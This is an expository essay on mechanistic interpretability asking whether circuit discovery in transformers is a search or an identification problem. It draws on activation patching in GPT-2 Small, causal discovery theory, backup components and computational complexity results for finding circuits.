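# Is circuit discovery in neural networks a search problem or an identification problem?

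## Circuits, interventions and the problem of identification

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A modern network has too many parts for anyone to follow at once, so researchers pick one behaviour, such as how a language model completes a certain kind of sentence, and look for the small part of the network that produces it. They call that part a circuit. Most methods are experimental. Researchers overwrite a value inside the network, let the computation continue, and see whether the output changes.

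Experiments like this fall under causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The field developed to study systems like patients and economies, where researchers can't see how the parts connect and experiments are slow, expensive or forbidden. A central problem in the field is identification, which is whether the available evidence, however much of it there is, can settle a causal question. In a neural network, by contrast, the code specifies how the parts connect, and a researcher can overwrite any internal value at will. Researchers disagree about whether identification is still a problem for neural networks or whether only a very large search remains.

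### A transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

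The layers contain attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads work in parallel, reading information from the stream at one token position and adding it to the stream at another. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, built from simple units called neurons) process each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a popular test case because of its size, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

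This description can be drawn as a computational graph, a diagram of nodes connected by arrows, or edges, with no loops. The nodes are the network's components, and each edge shows that one component's output enters another's input. Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 3 feeds every later component directly, not only those in layer 4, so the number of edges grows quickly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 Small with 32,923 edges. The graph treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately, since the query and key determine which tokens the head draws on and the value determines what it carries over from them.

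A circuit is a subgraph hypothesised to produce a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this definition operational because the resulting circuit depends on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and score the result.

Researchers also choose the level of detail. A component can be a whole MLP, a single neuron, or something that is not in the original network. The main example of the last kind is the sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations (its internal values) from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and many features are easier to label than neurons. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that this training yields a sparse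 set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but does not establish that it is the only such set.

### One patching experiment

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number greater than 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) first studied the task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using slightly longer sentences. They scored the model by the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, which gives a score between −100% and 100%. GPT-2 Small averages 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

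Does head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1, counting from zero) contribute to this? Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out, answers with three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the researcher stores the output of head 9.1.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". Nearly every ending is now valid, so some probability goes to endings such as "05" or "12" that would be wrong after 1517. Scored against 17, the model does worse.
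3. In the patched run, the model processes the 1501 prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of head 9.1 with the stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream of the head proceeds as usual from the altered value.

What remains is to compare the outputs. With any score that the corruption lowers, one can express the effect of the patch as

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

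A result near 0 means the patch had almost no effect, and a result of 1 means this one head's output fully restored the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda repeated the procedure for every head, averaged over 300 prompts, and looked for effects that stood out. Heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 stood out when they measured the change in the whole output distribution. When they measured the difference in logits, 10.4 also stood out, and when they measured probability, 6.9 no longer did.

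One can also patch in the other direction, putting the value from the 1501 prompt into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. The two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy case in which a component C produces the right output only if A and B both carry the right value. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the output. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A alone repairs the output, and corrupting A alone does no damage. Finding that a single patch has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the component is idle.

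Corrupting a component inside a clean run is a form of ablation, which means removing a component's information. Cruder forms replace the component's value with zero or with its average over many inputs. Using its value from another chosen input removes less information. Changing 1517 to 1501 keeps the grammar, the century and the fact that the sentence is about a war, so the experiment detects only components that handle the difference between the two years.

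Researchers can overwrite edges as well as components. Hanna and colleagues replaced what MLP 10 sends directly to the output with its value from an "01" prompt, leaving what it sends to layer 11 unchanged, and performance fell by 56%. The indirect route accounted for a drop of 16%. They assembled a circuit by working backwards from the output in this way, then tested it as a whole. They fed nearly the entire model "01" prompts, using the real prompt only along the circuit's paths, and the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they used "01" prompts along the circuit's paths and the real prompt everywhere else, the score fell to −36.6%.

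The 89.5% measures circuit faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Conmy and colleagues later wrote out a version of the same circuit edge by edge. This version has 262 edges, under 1% of the graph, and scores 72% on prompts where the full model scores 84%.

### When data leave a causal question open

Suppose half the pupils at a school eat breakfast. Of those pupils, 80% pass the final exam, compared with only 40% of the others. Would more pupils pass if everyone ate breakfast?

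Two different accounts predict exactly the figures that the school recorded. In the first, who eats breakfast is a matter of chance, and eating it raises a pupil's chance of passing from 40% to 80%. In the second, breakfast has no effect on passing. Half the pupils come from well-organised homes, which ensure that they eat breakfast and give them an 80% chance of passing, while the other half never eat breakfast and have a 40% chance. The home is then a hidden common cause of breakfast and marks. If the school gave every pupil breakfast, the pass rate would rise to 80% on the first account but stay at 60% on the second. Recording the same information for another million pupils would not show which account is right. Someone would have to record the pupils' homes as well, or hand out breakfasts at random.

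Causal inference makes this precise with structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over external inputs. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a chosen value and leaves the other functions unchanged, as giving everyone breakfast does. A causal quantity is identified, relative to some evidence and assumptions, if every model that fits them implies the same value for it. Sometimes the evidence narrows the answer only to a set of hypotheses that it cannot distinguish, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class.

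A network fits this definition unusually well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network together with a distribution of prompts as a structural causal model, with the activations as variables and the computational graph as the causal graph. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, likewise take the computational graph as the full causal graph between input and output. They measure a component's importance by its indirect effect, which is the output score on a normal run minus the score when an intervention sets that component to some other value. Researchers can get the second score by running the network again with the intervention, whereas in a hospital or a school they cannot observe the second outcome for the same person at the same moment.

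### Identification, estimation and search

Identification, estimation and search are easy to confuse. Identification concerns whether the evidence determines the answer, and estimation concerns how precisely a sample reveals it. Search concerns how to find something that passes a stated test when there are too many candidates to try them all.

For the Greater-Than task, estimation is a minor problem. The scores behind the 81.7% average have a standard deviation of 19.3 points, so with 10,000 prompts the standard error is about 0.2 points. Hanna and colleagues drew their sentences from 120 nouns and 768 start years, which gives 92,160 possible prompts. Running all of them would eliminate the sampling error.

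If any subset of the 32,923 edges may be a circuit, a search has 2^32,923 candidates to consider, a number with more than 9,900 digits. Scoring one candidate on a batch of prompts takes little compute, but scoring all of them is infeasible, so researchers rely on shortcuts such as ACDC, the edge-pruning algorithm of Conmy and colleagues.

Whether identification is still a problem depends on what one wants to identify. A researcher can compute the effect of a particular patch on particular prompts, but identifying a circuit is less straightforward. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that the system is "fully accessible" and that "arbitrary interventions are possible", but names non-identifiability as the root of the field's troubles. It reaches this conclusion by defining identifiability in terms of explanations. Given the causal questions an explanation must answer, the kinds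 of explanation allowed and the measure of error, the task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from symmetries one has agreed to ignore. The task is therefore non-identifiable if several incompatible circuits share the lowest error.

The important difference from the school case is that two different subgraphs of the same network can both reproduce its behaviour without contradicting each other, whereas the two accounts of breakfast cannot both be true. The subgraphs conflict only when someone claims that one of them is *the* mechanism. One can read such a tie as a failure of identification, or as a search problem whose test was too loose to pick one subgraph.

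Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, take the first reading, which they summarise as "Validation is not identification". They argue that a high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is consistent with the model, but that calling the circuit the cause requires further assumptions. For activation patching they list three: that the circuit includes all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the output score captures the property of interest. None of the papers they audited has a section setting out such assumptions. However, the samples were small (ten papers chosen by hand, and thirty judged from abstracts and publication details), and a missing section does not make an assumption false. Someone who favours the search reading can fairly reply that the first two assumptions concern facts about the network, which further interventions could in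 principle check. The third cannot be checked that way because it is part of the objective, meaning everything that fixes what counts as a good circuit: the prompts, the score, the kind of ablation, the level of detail and the penalty on size.

Even a circuit that everyone accepted would have to be made readable, because nobody can hold 262 edges in mind. Hanna and colleagues summarize theirs in a couple of sentences: attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and MLPs 9 to 11 together raise the probability of later years. That summary leaves things out, and it took a good deal of analysis beyond finding the edges.

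No single author states the whole argument examined here, but its parts combine as follows. A network's causal graph is known exactly, and anyone with access to its internals can carry out any intervention, so the classical problem of identification, in which hidden causes make a question unanswerable, disappears. Circuit discovery is hard instead because researchers must search an astronomical number of subgraphs, choose an objective that defines which subgraph to look for, and compress the result into something people can understand.

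## What causal theory says when the graph is known and interventions are free

Causal discovery is the part of causal inference that studies how to work out which variables in a system cause which others. Its theorems establish how much a researcher can learn by observing a system, how many experiments it takes to learn the rest, and what assumptions these results require. A neural network meets some of those assumptions by construction and makes others irrelevant, which is the main theoretical support for the view that circuit discovery is a search problem.

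### What observation leaves open

Consider three binary variables, X, Y and Z, in three possible graphs. In each graph, one variable is a fair coin flip, and each of the other two copies the variable pointing to it with 90% accuracy. The coin flip is X in the chain X→Y→Z, Y in the fork X←Y→Z, and Z in the reversed chain X←Y←Z.

These three systems produce identical data, in that each of the eight combinations of values has the same probability in all three. In each system, Y agrees with each neighbour 90% of the time, and X agrees with Z 82% of the time, since they match whenever both copies succeed or both fail. X and Z are therefore correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases that share the same value of Y.

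Researchers call graphs that imply the same independences Markov equivalent. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) gives the standard criterion. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring arrow direction, and have the same v-structures, which are places where two unconnected variables both point into a third. In the v-structure X→Y←Z, X and Z are independent overall but become correlated among cases with the same Y, so observation can tell it apart from the chains and the fork.

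Now suppose a researcher sets Y by flipping a separate coin. Nothing else influences Y any more, so this cuts every arrow into Y, but it leaves the arrows out of Y in place. The three systems then behave differently:

| True structure | Y agrees with X | Y agrees with Z |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 50% | 90% |
| X←Y→Z | 90% | 90% |
| X←Y←Z | 90% | 50% |

One experiment has settled what no amount of observation could.

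### How many experiments it takes

Randomizing a variable shows what it influences but hides what influences it, so recovering a larger graph takes several experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) shows that if each experiment can randomize only one of N variables, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case all of them are needed. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables at once, independently of each other, the number falls to log₂(N) + 1. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

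So few are enough because each of the 1,024 variables can be given its own ten-digit binary label. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each of the 523,776 pairs, some experiment randomizes one variable but not the other. If the two stay associated whatever else one holds constant, an arrow runs from the randomized variable to the other. If they don't, either the arrow runs the other way or there is no arrow. An eleventh round, in which the researcher only observes, shows whether there is an arrow between them. That round is necessary because the variable labelled 1111111111 is randomized in all of the first ten experiments, so they can't show what points into it.

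The number of experiments needed depends heavily on how many variables one can randomize together. With at most 16 at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for this case gives 191 experiments for the same 1,024 variables. In all these results, the worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is connected. A transformer is fairly close to that, since each component feeds every component in later layers.

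These results assume that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones, that sample selection creates no associations, and that the system has no feedback loops. They also assume that each experiment reveals the true independences between variables, as if it had unlimited data, so an "experiment" here is a whole study, not a single run.

The remaining assumption, causal faithfulness, is that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection rather than a coincidence. Suppose a fertilizer speeds up a plant's growth but attracts insects that slow it by exactly the same amount. Fertilizer and growth would then look unrelated, and a researcher who trusted the data would leave out a real cause. Choo and Shiragur note that such exact cancellations have probability zero under many natural ways of assigning a system's parameters, but the assumption can still fail in practice,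 especially with limited data.

Some researchers use weaker assumptions. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) assumes only that intervening on one variable shifts another's distribution by more than some threshold exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. This allows for hidden common causes, but still requires a detectable effect wherever there is a causal path.

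### What a network supplies

Under all these assumptions, eight experiments would be enough to recover the connections among GPT-2 Small's 156 attention heads and MLPs. Nobody needs to run them, because the model's code already specifies those connections.

Hidden common causes aren't a concern either, provided the graph includes all the components. Two heads may be correlated because they receive input from the same prompt and the same earlier layers, but both are in the graph. A run of the network contains no feedback. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the next input, which extends the graph without creating a loop. Selecting which prompts to study limits which prompts the conclusions cover, but it doesn't distort the measured effect on any one of them.

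There is also no noise. As Asiaee notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the input and the intervention together determine every activation and output.

The absence of noise would make the graph harder to discover from data. If Y copies X perfectly and Z copies Y perfectly, then among cases with the same X, Y never varies, so it can't be correlated with Z. The graph doesn't imply this independence between Y and Z given X, so it violates the causal faithfulness assumption, and an algorithm that relied on the assumption could delete the real edge Y→Z. Researchers who have the code don't infer edges from independences, so they need neither the assumption nor unlimited data on independences.

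Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, which the statistician Paul Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. Researchers can randomize and compare group averages, but the averages don't show the effect on any individual. They can also assume that the timing of a treatment doesn't matter and that earlier treatments leave no trace, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off to see what it controls. These assumptions are usually doubtful for people, but a network with fixed weights satisfies them, because processing a prompt doesn't change the weights and a researcher can run the same prompt again under any intervention.

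This makes it possible to compute quantities that even a perfect randomized trial can't reveal. Suppose a school hands out breakfasts at random, and 80% of the pupils who get one pass an exam, against 40% of those who don't. The share of pupils who would pass with breakfast and fail without it could be 40%, if breakfast never does any harm, or 60%, if breakfast makes another 20% fail who would otherwise have passed. Both answers fit the trial. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, give this type of quantity as an example of something no randomized experiment can measure, and point out that someone with the full structural causal model can compute it. For a network, that means running each prompt with and without an ablation and counting how many answers go from right to wrong.

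Joshi and colleagues are more doubtful about claims of what a model would have output for the same prompt under a different intervention. They hold that such claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision" and require a structural model specifying what stays fixed. For claims about components, though, the network is that structural model. Their own worked example, about a model's refusal to answer a harmful prompt, allows for a finding that a given change to the activations would have caused a refusal on that run. Their doubt has more force for claims about a concept such as honesty, because no line of code specifies which activations represent honesty, so identification may become a problem again.

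A component's exact effect on one prompt may not generalize to others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that these effects vary widely between inputs, and they therefore argue that circuit discovery is a problem of statistical estimation. This is a serious practical warning, but the sampling error in an average effect shrinks as one runs more prompts, unlike the ambiguity between a chain and a fork. Asiaee's simplest bound implies that 738 randomly drawn runs, with the number fixed in advance, are enough to estimate any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

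The bound doesn't specify the population to average over. Asiaee requires researchers to state both a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Swapping each of an explanation's variables with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5, and an explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### From full access to a search

Put together, the theory supports the following argument:

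1. Anyone who has a full structural causal model can compute every observational, interventional and counterfactual quantity defined on it.
2. A network's code, together with a set of prompts, is a full structural causal model of its components.
3. A circuit's score on a stated test, such as circuit faithfulness under a particular ablation, is a quantity of this kind.
4. For any given subgraph and finite set of prompts, then, a finite number of runs shows whether the subgraph passes.
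5. There are far too many subgraphs to test them all, so the difficulty lies in finding one that passes.

By this argument, every subgraph has a definite score, but subgraphs can still tie, which some critics count as a failure of identification. Some also dispute step 2 when the variables are concepts rather than components.

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) argues that researchers have much better access to an artificial network than neuroscientists have to a brain. Neuroscientists struggle to map how neurons connect, and even a complete map wouldn't tell them how strong each connection is. Researchers can read both the connections and their strengths directly from an artificial network. They can also record every neuron without noise, ablate any of them, and come back years later to the same unchanged network. Olah still calls separating causation from correlation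 one of the thorniest issues in understanding neurons. A neuron that responds to dog heads might be detecting only an ear, and researchers don't know the full range of functions it could be performing.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a similar list: known weights, exact observations, perfectly reproducible experiments, and arbitrarily precise interventions at any point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that understanding remains elusive despite these advantages. In their view, the variables worth knowing about are generally features that researchers have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles, rather than neurons or weights.

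*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) argues that because networks are closed and controlled systems, the usual challenges that come from a lack of observability "simply do not arise". According to the paper, the challenge is instead to find high-level regularities that leave out irrelevant detail.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of language models, gives the fullest statement. It describes the difficulties of causal analysis in neural networks as almost the opposite of those elsewhere. Researchers know the causal model "with complete certainty", can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once. But the model has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning, and the right unit of analysis is unclear. This account covers the size of the problem and the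 need to make the result readable, but it covers the choice of objective only in part, as uncertainty about the level of detail.

### Causal discovery is also a search

One objection is that this contrast makes circuit discovery look better than it should, because it compares it with only half of causal discovery. Even when identification is not in doubt, the right graph still has to be found. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. In 1996 David Chickering proved that finding a graph that scores above a given threshold on a standard measure of fit is NP-complete, even if each variable can have at most two direct causes. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek showed in 2004 that finding the best graph remains NP-hard even with a very large sample and an oracle that answers any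 question about independence.

Choosing experiments can also be a hard search problem. Choo and Shiragur cite a proof that finding the minimum-cost set of interventions to recover a graph is NP-hard. They also construct cases in which a researcher who already has the graph can confirm the direction of certain edges with a single intervention, while one who has to discover those directions can need as many interventions as it takes to touch every one of those edges.

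*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) likens standard circuit discovery to constraint-based causal discovery, which tests possible edges for dependence and keeps the strong ones. Both methods need a separate measurement for each component or edge, so they take more computation as the graph grows.

The objection refutes any claim that search is peculiar to neural networks, and to that extent the contrast is one of emphasis. But a real difference would remain even with unlimited computing power. Someone with only observational data on X, Y and Z still couldn't tell the two chains and the fork apart, whereas a researcher looking for circuits could score every subgraph and list all those that pass. The list might be long, and the circuits on it might suggest different explanations of the network, but no fact about the components would be missing.

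### Causes that single interventions miss

A more damaging objection is that exact measurements can still mislead. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks shatter it together. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so neither throw made a difference when judged one at a time.

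The simplest version in a network is a component that computes A OR B, with A and B both equal to 1, so the output is 1. Ablating A by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1 because B is still on, and ablating B leaves it at 1 because A is still on. Both effects are zero. Even with no noise or sampling error, a researcher who kept only components with an individual effect would discard both of the output's causes. Ablating A and B together changes the output to 0.

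Patching in the other direction, by restoring parts of a corrupted run, finds both causes because restoring either one alone brings the output back to 1, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which analyses circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates, notes that most work on circuit discovery corrupts parts of a clean run, the direction that misses an OR. Mueller recommends using both directions.

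Single-component experiments can miss every component of a circuit, even when they include both ablation and restoration. Let the output be (A AND B) OR (C AND D), with all four components on. Ablating any one of them changes nothing, because the other pair is intact. Starting from a run with all four ablated, restoring any one also changes nothing, because its partner is still off. Restoring pairs reveals the structure, because the output turns on when A and B are restored together, or C and D, but stays off for the other four pairs.

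The remedy is to intervene on sets of components, but there are very many possible sets. GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLPs form 12,090 pairs, about 23.7 million groups of four, and roughly 9 × 10⁴⁶ groups of all sizes combined. Mueller accepts that testing all combinations is intractable and suggests a compromise, greedy search, which builds a set by taking the best available step each time. But in the example with four components, every first step looks equally useless.

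Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each makes a measurable difference on its own. There is better evidence for preemption, a related pattern in which a backup takes over only when the main cause is missing.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer of attention heads at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, using values from other prompts. The model was completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally push down the leading answer did so less strongly. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit. Ablating one layer therefore still gives some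 signal, but a much weaker one than the layer's contribution in the intact model would suggest.

Their toy model is an extreme case in which a component x passes on a value u, and a backup adds u only if x has changed. Setting x to 0 leaves the output at u, so x has no total effect despite having a direct path to the output. Even the weaker assumption that every causal path leaves a visible trace fails here. A researcher who has the code can see the path and the backup, and can disable both. But the code doesn't determine whether x or the backup is responsible for the output, because that depends on what one means by a cause. McGrath and colleagues raise this question without settling it.

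The other problem Mueller raises is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have survived without it. Similarly, a component can strongly affect a second component that strongly affects the output, yet have little or no effect on the output.

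This affects what a circuit leaves out. Mueller re-examined a published circuit of sparse autoencoder features that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number in a sequence, but nothing leading into it. Mueller ran the same method again with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed into features for sequences of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. The new circuit also included features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect the choice of text more than the general ability to count. Including every local cause in this way would soon make a circuit too large to read.

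Neither problem is an identification problem in the classical sense, because in each example some further intervention reveals the missing dependence. Mueller concludes that counterfactual methods are still the most practical for networks because counterfactuals are so easy to obtain. But a researcher can no longer rank components one at a time and keep the best, and has to decide whether a circuit should include backups and local causes.

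That decision also affects what a search returns. Suppose a procedure goes through the components of A OR B in order, permanently ablating each one that it can remove without changing the output. It will remove whichever component it tests first and keep the other. The remaining component reproduces the output perfectly, so the result gives no sign that the removed one could do the same.

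## What complexity theory says about the search

Twelve components have 4,096 subsets, which a researcher could test in about four seconds at one subset per millisecond. Forty components have about a trillion subsets, which would take 35 years at the same speed. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small has almost 33,000 edges.

There are too many subsets to test them all, but finding a good circuit may still be easy. Suppose a company wants to link 40 towns using as little cable as possible. There are more than 10^60 layouts, yet the company can find the best one by repeatedly adding the shortest cable that doesn't close a loop. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) use this problem, called the minimum spanning tree, to warn against judging difficulty by the number of candidates. They worked out which questions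 about circuits have a similarly efficient algorithm and which almost certainly don't.

### What counts as hard

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.

NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check a completed sudoku grid, even a very large one that may be hard to fill in. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. The standard conjecture, P ≠ NP, is that no such algorithm exists. The hardness results for circuits depend on this conjecture or on similar ones.

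Σ2p-complete problems are even harder, if a related conjecture is true. A typical one is to find a choice that works in every possible case, so even checking one choice can mean going through an enormous number of cases.

Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity stays small. Testing every set of 10 neurons in a network of 10,000 would take about 3 × 10³³ tests. An algorithm whose exponential part involved only the 10 might take 2¹⁰ × 10,000² steps, or about 10¹¹. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind and fixed-parameter intractable if it doesn't, in which case keeping the quantity small isn't enough. A problem is inapproximable, in some stated sense, if no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal answer.

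### Finding a small sufficient circuit

The central problem in Adolfi and colleagues' work is to find a set of neurons that reproduces a multilayer perceptron's output on one input when every other neuron is set to zero. The set must fit within a given size limit, and the algorithm must report if no such set exists. The problem is NP-complete, although checking a candidate set takes only one run of the network.

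Full access to the network does not remove the difficulty, because the solver is already given the network with all its weights. One network in their proofs illustrates this. Suppose we know which of 1,000 people know each other, and want to find out whether any 20 of them all know one another. This is an instance of a classic NP-complete problem. The network has an input neuron for each person, a hidden neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A hidden neuron turns on only if both of its people are on. The output turns on if at least 190 hidden neurons are on, because 20 people form 190 pairs.

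If switching on every input turns on the output, can 211 neurons keep it on by themselves? They would have to include the output neuron, 190 hidden neurons and the input neurons for everyone in the pairs those hidden neurons represent. Nineteen people form only 171 pairs, so 190 pairs involve at least 20 people, and exactly 20 only if they all know one another. Anyone who could quickly find small sufficient circuits could therefore quickly find groups of mutual acquaintances. Adolfi and colleagues use this network to prove a similar result about inputs, and the argument also works for circuits. The network's wiring is completely known, with a single hidden layer and every weight either 0 or 1.

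They call this version of the problem local, because the circuit has to match the network only on a known, finite set of inputs. In the global version, it has to match on every possible input, and the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Most circuit research addresses the local version. For example, the Greater-Than task has 92,160 prompts, whereas GPT-2 Small could receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens.

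An explanation that holds locally, for a given set of inputs, may not hold globally, for every possible input. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example involving a model's inputs rather than its components. A classifier of handwritten digits receives each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to recover every prediction. Over all 4.3 billion combinations of values, 15 are needed, and for each of the four extra blocks Simas found a pair of inputs that shows why the classifier needs it. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified model seems faithful on one dataset but fails on another.

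The gap also limits the claim that circuit discovery is a search problem. If a search problem has too many candidates but each is easy to test, only the local problem qualifies. The global problem has no fast general test for even one candidate. The code still determines the answer, so this isn't a case of two networks that no experiment could tell apart. But in practice, a researcher who has tested a circuit on some prompts has to generalise from that sample.

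The sufficient-circuit problem remains fixed-parameter intractable even if the network is shallow, with few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the circuit itself is small. It is also inapproximable in all five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered. For example, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and none is guaranteed to give the right answer with high probability on every network.

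### Other questions about circuits

Researchers don't always want a sufficient circuit. They may want to know which neurons they can remove to break a behaviour, or how much redundancy supports it. These are the main results:

| Task | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: find a small set of neurons that reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
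| Ablation: find a small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: find a small set that produces a target output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessity: find a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Counting: count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimality: find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't lose | Polynomial time | Open |
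| Gnostic neurons: find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Polynomial time | Open |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and theorists generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in Σ2p. The number of good circuits matters because a heuristic is more likely to find one if there are many, but researchers have no general way to count them outside networks small enough to enumerate.

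Necessity is an appealing criterion because removing a necessary set of components breaks every circuit that could produce the behaviour, including any backups. It is also especially hard to confirm, because doing so requires ruling out every sufficient circuit that avoids the set.

Gnostic neurons, also called grandmother neurons or concept neurons, are easy to find because each neuron can be judged on its own. A researcher runs the network on two sets of inputs, records every activation, and keeps the neurons that always reach some threshold on one set and never on the other. In the hard problems, by contrast, whether a neuron belongs in the answer depends on which other neurons are in it.

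Combinations of neurons are easier to test when a researcher has a short list of candidates. Adolfi and colleagues also studied whether a behaviour survives the removal of any group of neurons, up to a given size, from a chosen list. Checking this is in general as hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the length of the list. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, which is few enough to test. Testing them would be a practical way to look for the backups and joint causes that single ablations miss.

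The local versions of sufficiency, ablation and patching are NP-complete, so a researcher can translate them into satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, and then use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. The global sufficiency problem almost certainly has no efficient translation into satisfiability.

In response to the hardness results, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes giving every edge a number for how much it belongs to the circuit, instead of ruling it in or out.

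### Greedy deletion and how it fails

Greedy deletion removes each component in turn if the circuit still passes without it. This is the procedure that kept only one component of A OR B. ACDC applies the same idea to edges. Greedy deletion tests each component once, so 32,000 edges take 32,000 tests.

Greedy deletion can fail even with three components. Suppose the output is C + A − B, with C = 2 and A = B = 1, and ablation sets a component to 0. The full network gives 2. Removing only A gives 1, removing only B gives 3, and removing only C gives 0. Every single removal changes the output, so greedy deletion keeps all three components, regardless of the order in which it tests them. But C alone also gives 2, because A and B cancel out. Greedy deletion misses this smaller circuit because it never tests removing A and B together.

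Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an example of the same form to prove that greedy deletion can miss smaller circuits. They then extend the example to 50 cancelling pairs, where greedy deletion returns 101 components although one would be enough. Components that oppose each other also occur in actual language models. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that normally push down a model's leading answer.

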